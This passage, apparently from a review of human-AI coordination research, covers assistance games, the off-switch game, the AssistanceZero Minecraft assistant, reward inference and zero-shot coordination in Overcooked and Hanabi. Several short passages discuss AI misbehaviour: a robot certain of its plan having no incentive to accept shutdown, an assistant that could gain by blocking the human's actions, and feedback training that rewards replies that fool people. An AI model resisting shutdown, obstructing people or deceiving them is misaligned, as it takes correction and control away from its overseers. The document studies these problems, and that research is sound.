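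With one human and one AI, most of these dangers disappear, because the AI has no majority to conform to and no other machine to collude with. Objective and preferential alignment now concern the same person, though they can still differ. For example, a cook may want soups delivered and also want to deliver them herself. An agent could satisfy both wishes and still block her path by going the opposite way around the ring-shaped kitchen. All three kinds of alignment concern the players' aims, and the paper treats coordination mainly as something that compatible objectives make possible. But two relief agents with the same objective, values and preferences could still each send their only helicopter to the same village.

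### Cooperation in place of alignment

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) find the usual framing of alignment unhelpful and want to replace it with cooperation. They imagine three competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. In a delegation game, this would count as good control, because every system did its job, but bad cooperation.

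The paper calls a design "solipsistic" if it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback, ignoring that people, institutions and other machines change their behaviour once a system is in use. Such interactions usually have several equilibria, some much better than others. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society selects beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones, and they argue that even a perfectly aligned system can move a society to a worse one. They argue that even a highly capable system could not solve this just by predicting everyone's reactions and planning for them, because people also react to predictions, as traders do in financial markets, and because those affected should have a say even when the prediction is right.

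This is a good argument against relying on alignment alone, but a weaker one for replacing it with cooperation. The paper calls a system aligned if it satisfies a specification of how it should behave, but a reservation system aligned with what diners want from the whole evening would at least have a reason to avoid phantom bookings. Cooperation also depends on goals, and the word "beneficial" in the definition raises the alignment question again. The two robots at the same end of the table have selected an equilibrium, but whether it is harmful depends on what the neighbours wanted.

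Two cooks who settle on a direction round the kitchen can fairly be described as selecting an equilibrium. An agent that always goes clockwise makes that choice for both of them, since the person's best response is to go clockwise too. The paper's main warning is that optimization is *self-undermining*, because the harder a system exploits regularities in people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change it, until the system's performance falls. This warning fits the kitchen less well, because the formal argument assumes that these changes hurt the system. In a common-payoff game, a person who adapts well raises the score for both players, as the Overcooked players did when they learned to keep clear of a rigid agent. Harm may come more slowly, through lost skills. Trivedi and colleagues cite evidence that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and a cook who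 leaves every difficult delivery to her agent may similarly get worse at them while the team's score stays high.

### Which senses of alignment does each position cover?

The four positions cover different parts of what it means for an AI to be aligned with a human partner:

| Position | Goal alignment | Behavioural compatibility | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe and colleagues | Largely outside the field | Yes, through common ground and conventions | Only trust in a partner's commitments |
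| Sourbut and colleagues | Yes, as individual alignment | Yes, but only between agents | No |
| Carichon and colleagues | Yes, for users and for society | Only as a result of compatible objectives | Long-term trust, as a topic for future research |
| Trivedi and colleagues | Implicit in the word "beneficial" | Yes, as the selection of an equilibrium | Partly, as legitimacy |

Legitimacy comes closest to acceptability. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an arrangement works only while the people in it accept it, and that otherwise they resist, work around it or withdraw. They have markets and legal systems in mind, but a Hanabi player also withdraws when she stops trying because she finds her partner hopeless.

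When a person plays Overcooked or Hanabi purely for points, the agent only has to coordinate with her and be a partner she is willing to keep playing with. If she wants something the score doesn't measure, the agent also has an alignment problem in the stricter sense.

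## What if only the human knows the goal?

An agent trained to raise the Overcooked score cannot discover that its partner would rather learn to run the kitchen herself. *Assistance games* model this ignorance. The human and the agent share one reward, but at the start only the human knows what it is.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define such a game by seven parts:

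- a set of states, such as all the ways a kitchen or a building site could look
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the assistant
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both have acted
- a set Θ of possible *reward parameters*, where each θ describes one thing the human might want
- a shared reward R(s, a, h; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ
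- a starting distribution over states and reward parameters, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight

Chance picks θ at the start, and only the human sees it. The value of the partnership is then

J(A, H) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ; θ) ]

where the average now also runs over θ. The human's policy H can depend on θ. The assistant's policy A can depend only on the states and actions it has seen so far, although θ determines its reward.

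Fern and Tadepalli had already studied nearly the same problem, which they called a hidden-goal decision process, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed the model further in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* and tested it on people in two simple games. They also built an assistant that predicted which computer folder a user was heading for and offered shortcuts. Their model treats the person as part of the environment, with a fixed way of behaving that need not be optimal. Hadfield-Menell's group instead modelled the person as a player who may change her behaviour to help the assistant understand her.

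The group named the game after *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's reward from her behaviour. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own might watch someone get coffee in the morning and then try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot tries to make sure she gets her coffee.

### Why it pays to wait and to accept correction

Once a designer fixes the human's policy H, the human becomes part of the assistant's surroundings, as the clone did in the Overcooked experiment. The assistant then faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which a single agent acts without seeing the whole state. The part it can't see is θ. It keeps a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible goal, and revises that belief by Bayes' rule whenever the human takes an action h:

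new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) · H(h | s, θ)

The last factor is the probability that a person who wants θ would take this action in state s. The agent then gives more weight to goals that made her action likely and less to the others.

A small building game with four equally likely goals and ten turns shows how much this helps. Each block fits only one goal. On each turn the assistant may place a block, which earns 1 point if it fits the human's goal and loses 1 point if it doesn't. The human places her first block during the first turn. That choice is 57 times as likely under one goal as under each of the others, so the assistant's belief in that goal rises from 25% to 57/(57 + 3) = 95%.

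Before it has seen her block, the assistant can expect 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points from a block of its own. Afterwards it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If it learns nothing more after that, three ways of playing compare as follows:

| What the assistant does | First turn | Other nine turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates its belief | −0.5 | −4.5 | −5 |
| Builds at once, then updates | −0.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
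| Waits one turn, then builds | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Most of the gain comes from watching, and waiting adds another half point. A block that is right with probability p is worth 2p − 1 points on average, so the assistant should place it only if p is above one half. Waiting a second turn would lose 0.9 points. If some block belonged to all four goals, the assistant should place it immediately.

The average is 8.1 points because the assistant scores 9 when it has the right goal, which is 95% of the time, and −9 when it has the wrong one. If the human breaks the first wrong block before the assistant's next turn and the assistant then stops building, a wrong guess loses 1 point instead of 9. The average rises to 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 1 = 8.5. Nobody has to program the assistant to respect corrections, because a correction is evidence about the reward it is trying to earn.

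*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this reasoning to the most drastic correction, switching the robot off. The robot can act, shut itself down for a payoff of zero, or let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) writes out these options formally. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting yields 2 on average. If the robot lets her decide and she always chooses correctly, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an average of 6. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, the average is 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. But a robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by letting her decide, and would lose whenever she chose wrongly. The robot therefore has an incentive to let her decide only if it is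 uncertain about what she wants and she is somewhat rational.

### Why the human has a reason to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an office-supplies example to show that the human should sometimes take an action that isn't best for her own task. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and can make two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

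If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the robot would take this as a preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. At the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while a person working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes people act as they would alone will therefore misjudge the preferences of anyone who has learned how it reacts.

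For this to work, the robot has to read "one of each" as "about equal". Hadfield-Menell's group calculates the best pair of policies as if one designer could program both players, and concedes that this is clearly infeasible in reality. An assistance game therefore has the same problem with conventions as Hanabi, in addition to the hidden goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for two players who meet repeatedly. They measure the algorithms by how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

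Computation was the other obstacle. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the environment involves no chance. But their proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. If she can ignore unhelpful actions without penalty, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. Even so, the games that researchers could solve remained tiny, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

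### Building a house from someone else's plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with about 10^400 possible goals. In this Minecraft task, a person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though few are valid at any moment. An action earns 1 point if it brings the site one block closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it moves the site one block further away. The plans come from houses that people built in an earlier study, and the researchers held out some for testing.

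They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that directly adjusts a policy towards actions followed by high reward. The assistant trained with a clone of human builders and learned to do almost nothing. Its reward was very noisy, because it also depended on the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the plan was sometimes wrong. The clearest signal early in training was that placing and breaking blocks lost points. The same failure in the four-goal game would be an assistant that learned not to build on the first turn but never discovered that watching makes it worthwhile to build on the second.

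To reduce the noise, Laidlaw's group tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. Together with a training bonus for placing correct blocks, this helped a little. But the group warns that the change could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can take her actions itself. Every block she places is then a point the assistant can no longer earn, whereas under a shared reward a correct block is worth the same whoever places it.

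AssistanceZero, the group's own method, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Such a search needs to know what happens after each move and how much it earns, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. The network therefore has four outputs, or *heads*:

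- The *policy head* suggests actions for the assistant.
- The *value head* estimates the reward still to come.
- The *goal head* gives a probability for each block type in each cell of the finished house.
- The *human-action head* predicts what the person will do next.

In each simulated line of play, the search picks a promising action for the assistant and draws a human action from the prediction. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predicted goals. When the search reaches a new situation, the value head estimates the remaining reward, and the search updates its estimates for all the actions that led there. After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often. In training, the policy head learns to copy the search's choices, the goal head learns from the actual plan, and the human-action head learns from the actual moves.

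Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with the same clone in 1,000 games, using houses that the assistants had never seen:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

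AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and used the policy head alone, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play. A version without memory contributed nothing to the house, as one would expect when the person's past actions are the only evidence of the plan.

### Eight models of a human builder

The group then asked which human model an assistant should train with. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, nine alone and nine with an experienced Minecraft player as assistant. They trained three models to imitate these recordings and two purely to earn points, using PPO and AlphaZero. They made three more with piKL, which combines an imitation model with a search for actions that earn points.

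The table below compares all eight with real people. Prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gave a high probability to what people did.

| Human model | Prediction error, people alone | Prediction error, people with an assistant | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
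| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The models trained for points build far too fast and predict people badly. The clones predict people best but build too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate. The piKL models come close to people in both speed and prediction. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all the other models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two models trained for points produced the worst.

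### The test with people

For the final comparison, the researchers trained a rival assistant by imitation, roughly as companies begin training chatbots. A network first learned to predict the actions in 10,000 simulated building sessions without seeing the plans, then trained on the recordings of the human assistant. With the piKL model as the builder, the imitation-trained assistant contributed 2.9% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 241. The AssistanceZero assistant contributed 26.0% and reduced them to 179. This test favours AssistanceZero, which had trained with the same builder model.

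Sixteen people then each built the same house five times: once for practice, once alone, once with each of the two AI assistants, and once with a human expert. The order varied, and participants were not told which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend about half a point or less either way. People also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

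Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often broke the remaining wrong ones. In one session, it had built the walls too high. After the participant broke a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

This is good evidence that an assistant trained entirely with a human model can help real people whose goal it doesn't know. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because the imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine recordings of a human assistant. The study also gave every participant a complete plan, which the game could display as translucent blocks. People who design a house while building it have no fixed θ for an assistant to infer.

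### What if the assistant misreads people?

The main objection to assistance games is that H(h | s, θ), the assistant's model of how people act on their goals, may be wrong. If it is, the assistant will draw the wrong conclusion with great confidence. Suppose the builder in the four-goal game is clumsier than the assistant assumes, and her first block points to the right goal only 40% of the time. The assistant is still 95% sure that it knows the goal. Over nine turns it earns 9 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −1.8 points on average, so she would be better off without it. Its overconfidence also weakens its reason to accept correction, which depended on its uncertainty about the goal.

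Much of the research assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose the better option but make random mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulations in which this assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, someone who plans only a few steps ahead may walk to a small nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off. An assistant that thinks she saw both will conclude that she values them about equally.

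The assistant may also be wrong about which options the human had. A builder might use oak because she doesn't know that the menu offers stone. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some errors of this kind are harmless on average, but in the most extreme case the assistant infers the opposite of the true reward. People may also still be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who learn by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward. Help from an assistant that ignored their learning was worse than no help in almost every case.

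Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In the worst case it can. For problems with continuous actions, they prove that a human model can be as close as one likes to the truth and still lead to a wildly wrong reward. But their construction places the person's odd behaviour at exactly the actions that the assistant happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur by accident. Under a further assumption, they prove a reassuring bound:

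E[ ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ̂ is the inferred reward parameter, and D measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model's predictions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over the situations she encounters. If D halves, so does the limit on the error. The constant c comes from the assumption, which is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. The paper also gives a simple navigation problem in which this assumption fails.

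To test this on human behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people landing a simulated spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the pad. As the researchers moved the human model from near-perfect piloting towards a clone of these players, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But the clone also served as the "true" human in this test, so the result is little evidence of how closely a clone matches real people. The bound covers only the error in the reward, and in some environments even a small error in the reward can lead to very bad actions.

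### Should the assistant expect to be taught?

A designer must also decide whether the robot should assume that people are trying to teach it. A *literal* robot assumes the person acts as if she were alone, while a *pragmatic* robot assumes she chooses her actions partly to inform it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a pragmatic robot paired with a person who isn't teaching always does worse than a literal robot paired with a person who is teaching. The literal assumption therefore looks safer.

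Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot may be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out only 20% sure of that. She places her block at the side. That is the only correct move for the wide shape but one of two correct moves for the tall shape, so the literal robot becomes only one-third sure that she wants the wide shape, and it puts its own block on top. If she had started on top, the robot would have added a block at the side, so neither move gets her the wide shape.

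A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted the tall shape would have started on top, because that move leaves no doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side as a clear request for the wide shape. With a starting belief of 20%, the average scores in this example are:

| Robot | Person acts as if alone | Person tries to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2.0 |

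The literal robot scores 2 with everyone who wants the tall shape and 0 with everyone who wants the wide one. The pragmatic robot works well for people who know how it interprets their moves. But half of the people who want the tall shape and don't think about the robot will start at the side, and it will misread them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pragmatic robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate. That is true for people who have learned how it interprets moves, so the argument depends on how readily people adapt. They prove their result only for games in which sending a clear signal has no downside for the person, and they checked it by calculation, without human participants.

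Another response is to rely less on inferring goals. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that agents trained on an inferred reward tend to finish tasks on their own when they should leave important decisions to the person. The researchers trained a coding assistant to maximize the user's *empowerment*, her ability to bring about the changes she wants. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a larger share of them. Such an assistant might suit the cook who wants to run the kitchen herself, because it would step back without having to guess why.

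### Assistants that can ask

An assistant can learn a goal more directly through language. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in assistance games where the actions are messages and the hidden goals are written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards single replies that people rate highly, including replies that fool them. In the proposed game, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and it would gain nothing by fooling the user because the judge knows the real task.

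Asking a question takes the human's time, however. If the builder in the four-goal game could tell the assistant her goal before the first turn, the assistant would earn 10 points instead of 8.1, so the answer is worth up to 1.9 points of her time. If she can easily correct a wrong block later, the assistant expects 8.5 points without asking, and the answer is worth only 1.5.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a language-model assistant that makes this calculation without extra training. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much those answers would improve its next action. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the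 user's effort in reading it and writing an answer.

In one test, the assistant had to cook in a simulated household for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The second test used ambiguous factual questions. When users could correct an answer after receiving it, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, while every other method needed more. Extra reasoning did not make up for the absence of REVOIR, since the small model GPT-5.4-mini on its own asked for very little clarification at anything above low reasoning effort and apparently used the effort to polish its answer.

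Inferring a goal from actions as they happen is harder, because a helper that commits too early may have to undo its work. *MindZero* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty of proactive help. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports simulations of a method that combined a language model with Bayesian reasoning. The method had the right goal among its top three guesses 90% of the time. It first guessed correctly about a quarter of the way through the task, but kept returning to wrong guesses until 60% of the task was over. It made more than 13 mistakes per task.

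The users in the REVOIR tests were language models too. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave the assistant a different user model from the one that played the user. The assistant's performance also held up when its model of the user was inaccurate. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer. The researchers say an important next step is a trial with real users and their idiosyncrasies.

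## Can an AI learn to fit people without data from people?

An assistant that infers a person's goal needs a model of how people act, and Laidlaw's group built its best models from recordings. Other researchers have tried to do without recordings by making arbitrary signals useless in training, training the agent with many simulated partners, giving those partners human-like preferences, or varying the task. All four replace the real person H in J(A, H) with something a computer can generate, so each depends on an assumption about how people play.

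### Making arbitrary signals useless

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine because they are worth more. But nothing distinguishes those nine, so agents from separate training runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Two strangers who think this through will both pull the tenth lever and get 0.9.

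Other-Play is a training method that finds the tenth lever. It uses the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine levers is one example. If Φ is the set of known symmetries and φ(A) is policy A after the relabelling φ, Other-Play maximizes

J_OP(A) = E[ J(A, φ(A)) ]

where the average runs over all φ in Φ with equal probability. The agent still plays with itself, but its partner may have swapped the labels. An agent that pulls the third lever therefore meets partners who pull each of the nine equally often, and it averages 0.11. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, so an agent that pulls it always gets 0.9.

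In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. During training, Other-Play gives each player its own random relabelling. Agents trained with self-play might use a "red" hint to mean "discard your fourth card" and a "blue" hint to mean "play your second". Under Other-Play, when a player points out the one red card in its partner's hand, the partner might see the hint as green in one game and yellow in the next, so the players can't use the choice of colour as a code. The partner still learns which card the hint refers to and that the hint was about colour.

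Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a strong self-play method and trained 12 agents of each kind, with different random seeds and network designs. During training, some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or neither.

| Training in Hanabi | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
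| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, apparently because it encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards. Combining the two worked best.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, and Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three (p = 0.004). The self-play agent was a strong baseline, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Teams lost all three lives in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% with self-play. Hu and colleagues let these teams keep their points, but under the standard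 rule they would have scored zero.

Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on a symmetry. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and that code stays the same when the colours are swapped. Someone must also supply the symmetries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that without known symmetries the method may reduce to self-play. Finding symmetries is computationally hard, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn approximate ones. Agents trained with 11 learned transformations averaged 23.59 points in Hanabi when their partners' policies were transformed in those ways.

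A deeper problem is that people use labels to coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same landmark, though the rules of the game don't favour it. Other-Play is designed to ignore such clues. In the X/Y game, swapping X and Y is a symmetry, so every policy earns exactly 5 under the Other-Play objective. The objective therefore doesn't favour Y, even if 80% of people use it.

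### Taking a hint literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, tackle codes that have nothing to do with symmetry. Their method separates how an agent interprets past moves from what it expects of future ones. It starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that picks moves at random. The new policy π₁ acts as if π₀ had made every move so far and π₁ will make every move from now on. The value of an action a after a history τ is

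Q(a | τ) = E[ R(s, a) + V₁(s′) ]

The average is over the hidden states s that would be likely if π₀ had made all past moves. R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and V₁ is the reward the team can expect from s′ onward if everyone follows π₁. The agent favours actions with a high Q.

A random player's hint reveals nothing about that player's intentions, so the agent learns only the literal fact that its card is red. But the agent also expects its partner to act sensibly on facts, so it still has a reason to give useful hints. An agent that learned the best response to a random player would have no reason to give useful hints, because its partner would ignore them.

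In a small test, Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or leave the game with 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5 points. Self-play agents use the lamp as a code that can differ between runs, so pairs from separate runs score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob assumes the lamp is random, so he would decline to guess. The lamp is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, leaving is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier in every training run.

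A literal reading ignores information that people expect their partners to use, so Hu and colleagues repeat the procedure. The literal agent, called level 1, becomes the new π₀ for level 2, and so on. In the red hint example, only a 1 can be played at the start of the game, and three of the ten red cards are 1s. Leaving aside the cards in view, level 1 gives the hinted card a 30% chance of being playable. Level 2 also accounts for a level 1 partner's tendency to give useful hints. If such a partner is four times as likely to give this hint when the card is playable, the probability rises to (0.3 × 4)/(0.3 × 4 + 0.7) = 63%. Considering why the partner gave the hint brings the agent closer to what an experienced human player would conclude.

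The researchers tested these agents in Hanabi with two unfamiliar kinds of partner. One mostly uses rank hints to tell its partner to play a card, and the other uses colour hints.

| Agent | With itself | With other runs | With the rank-hinting agent | With the colour-hinting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
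| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

The level 1 score shows how well a team can do in Hanabi without any conventions. Other-Play's runs agree with each other largely because they all settle on rank hints, and the rank-hinting agent is one of those runs. Their scores collapse when they play with a partner that prefers colour hints. Off-Belief Learning does better across the range of partners, and it also scores higher than Other-Play when paired with a bot cloned from human games.

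In theory, Off-Belief Learning turns each starting policy into exactly one new policy, so separate training runs must agree. This holds only when players take turns. In a game like X/Y, where both players choose at once, the method is identical to self-play and may settle on either convention. A designer can impose an order of moves for training, but a different order may produce a different agent. The method also assumes that people mean their hints factually and that their reasoning builds up from there in the same steps as the method. Human players often introduce new conventions during a game, which these agents cannot pick up. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gets competitive results with a simpler hierarchy that needs no list of symmetries. Each level learns to respond to the level below, and all levels train at the same time.

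### Training with a crowd

*Fictitious Co-Play*, the method of Strouse and colleagues, keeps the arbitrary conventions and prepares the agent for many of them. It has two stages. In the first, 32 agents learn Overcooked separately by self-play from different random seeds, so that they settle on different habits. The researchers save each agent untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. These 96 saved policies form the pool P. In the second stage, a new agent learns the best response to the pool by maximizing

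E[ J(A, B) ], with B drawn at random from P

The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it might play with a cook who moves clockwise, one who moves anticlockwise and a beginner who wanders about.

The agent did much better when its training pool included beginners, which were earlier versions of its partners. Paired with a human proxy, it averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 if it had trained only with fully trained partners. Paired with untrained partners, it averaged 8.6, compared with 1.0. Varying the partners' network designs brought no further improvement once the pool included the earlier versions.

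Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online to play 20 one-minute games each, with different agents and kitchens in random order. After every two games, participants compared their last two partners. The Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries with people than agents trained by self-play, by population-based training or with a human clone (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred it to all three. It blocked people less and, much like people, favoured one pot only slightly, while the other agents strongly favoured a single pot.

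This is strong evidence that a varied pool can replace a small set of recordings in these kitchens. It doesn't show that recordings are unnecessary, because the human clone learned from half of just five games per kitchen. The clone was still comparable to those in Carroll's study, scoring higher in three kitchens and lower in two.

A pool of simulated partners helps only if some of them resemble the people the agent will meet, and separate training runs may not provide enough variety. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* tests this with four agents that must each reach a different one of four destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but only 236 with agents from other runs. The paper's method creates variety by penalizing simulated partners for entering certain states, which forces them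 to find another way to do the task. Its agents scored 957 with agents from other runs. In Overcooked tests with 40 people, they also outscored Fictitious Co-Play and five other methods in all five original kitchens.

An average score over the pool can also hide failures. An agent that earns 10 points with 90% of partners and nothing with the rest averages 9, which is higher than the average of an agent that earns 8 with everyone. Li and colleagues call such failures cooperative incompatibility. Their method gives extra weight in training to partners that the agent handles badly, but this cannot help with kinds of partners missing from the pool.

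### Partners who want something else

Every agent in a Fictitious Co-Play pool has learned to maximize the official score, but people may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao et al., 2023) gives an example from a kitchen that accepts both onion and tomato soup. The tomatoes are further away, so all the agents in the pool learn to make only onion soup. When a person starts a tomato soup, the trained agent adds onions to the pot, and the mixture is worthless.

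Yu's group developed *hidden-utility self-play* to fill this gap. Each simulated partner gets a private reward

R_w = w₁ · e₁ + w₂ · e₂ + …

Here each e records whether an event has occurred, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and each w is a random weight. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes keeps fetching them, even when onions would earn more. This partner learns alongside a second player that maximizes the official score. After training many such pairs, the researchers keep the partners whose behaviour differs most. They mix these with ordinary score-seeking agents to make a pool of 36, and train the final agent as a best response to the pool.

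Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing has a private reward that can account for it. The method is therefore very general in theory, but in practice it covers only preferences about events that the designer lists. It can't represent a person who likes to keep the left counter clear, for example, unless the list includes an event involving that counter. The proof also doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

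With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the hidden-utility agent scored 277.9, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 15.6. The researchers then tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then tried to score as many points as possible. They clearly preferred the hidden-utility agent, which was the only one that ever correctly added a tomato to a half-filled pot of tomatoes. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, it scored 382.5, while the other agents scored between 317 and 324. In two simpler kitchens with only onions, all the agents scored about the same with people. Preparing for unusual preferences therefore helped most in kitchens where people could act on them.

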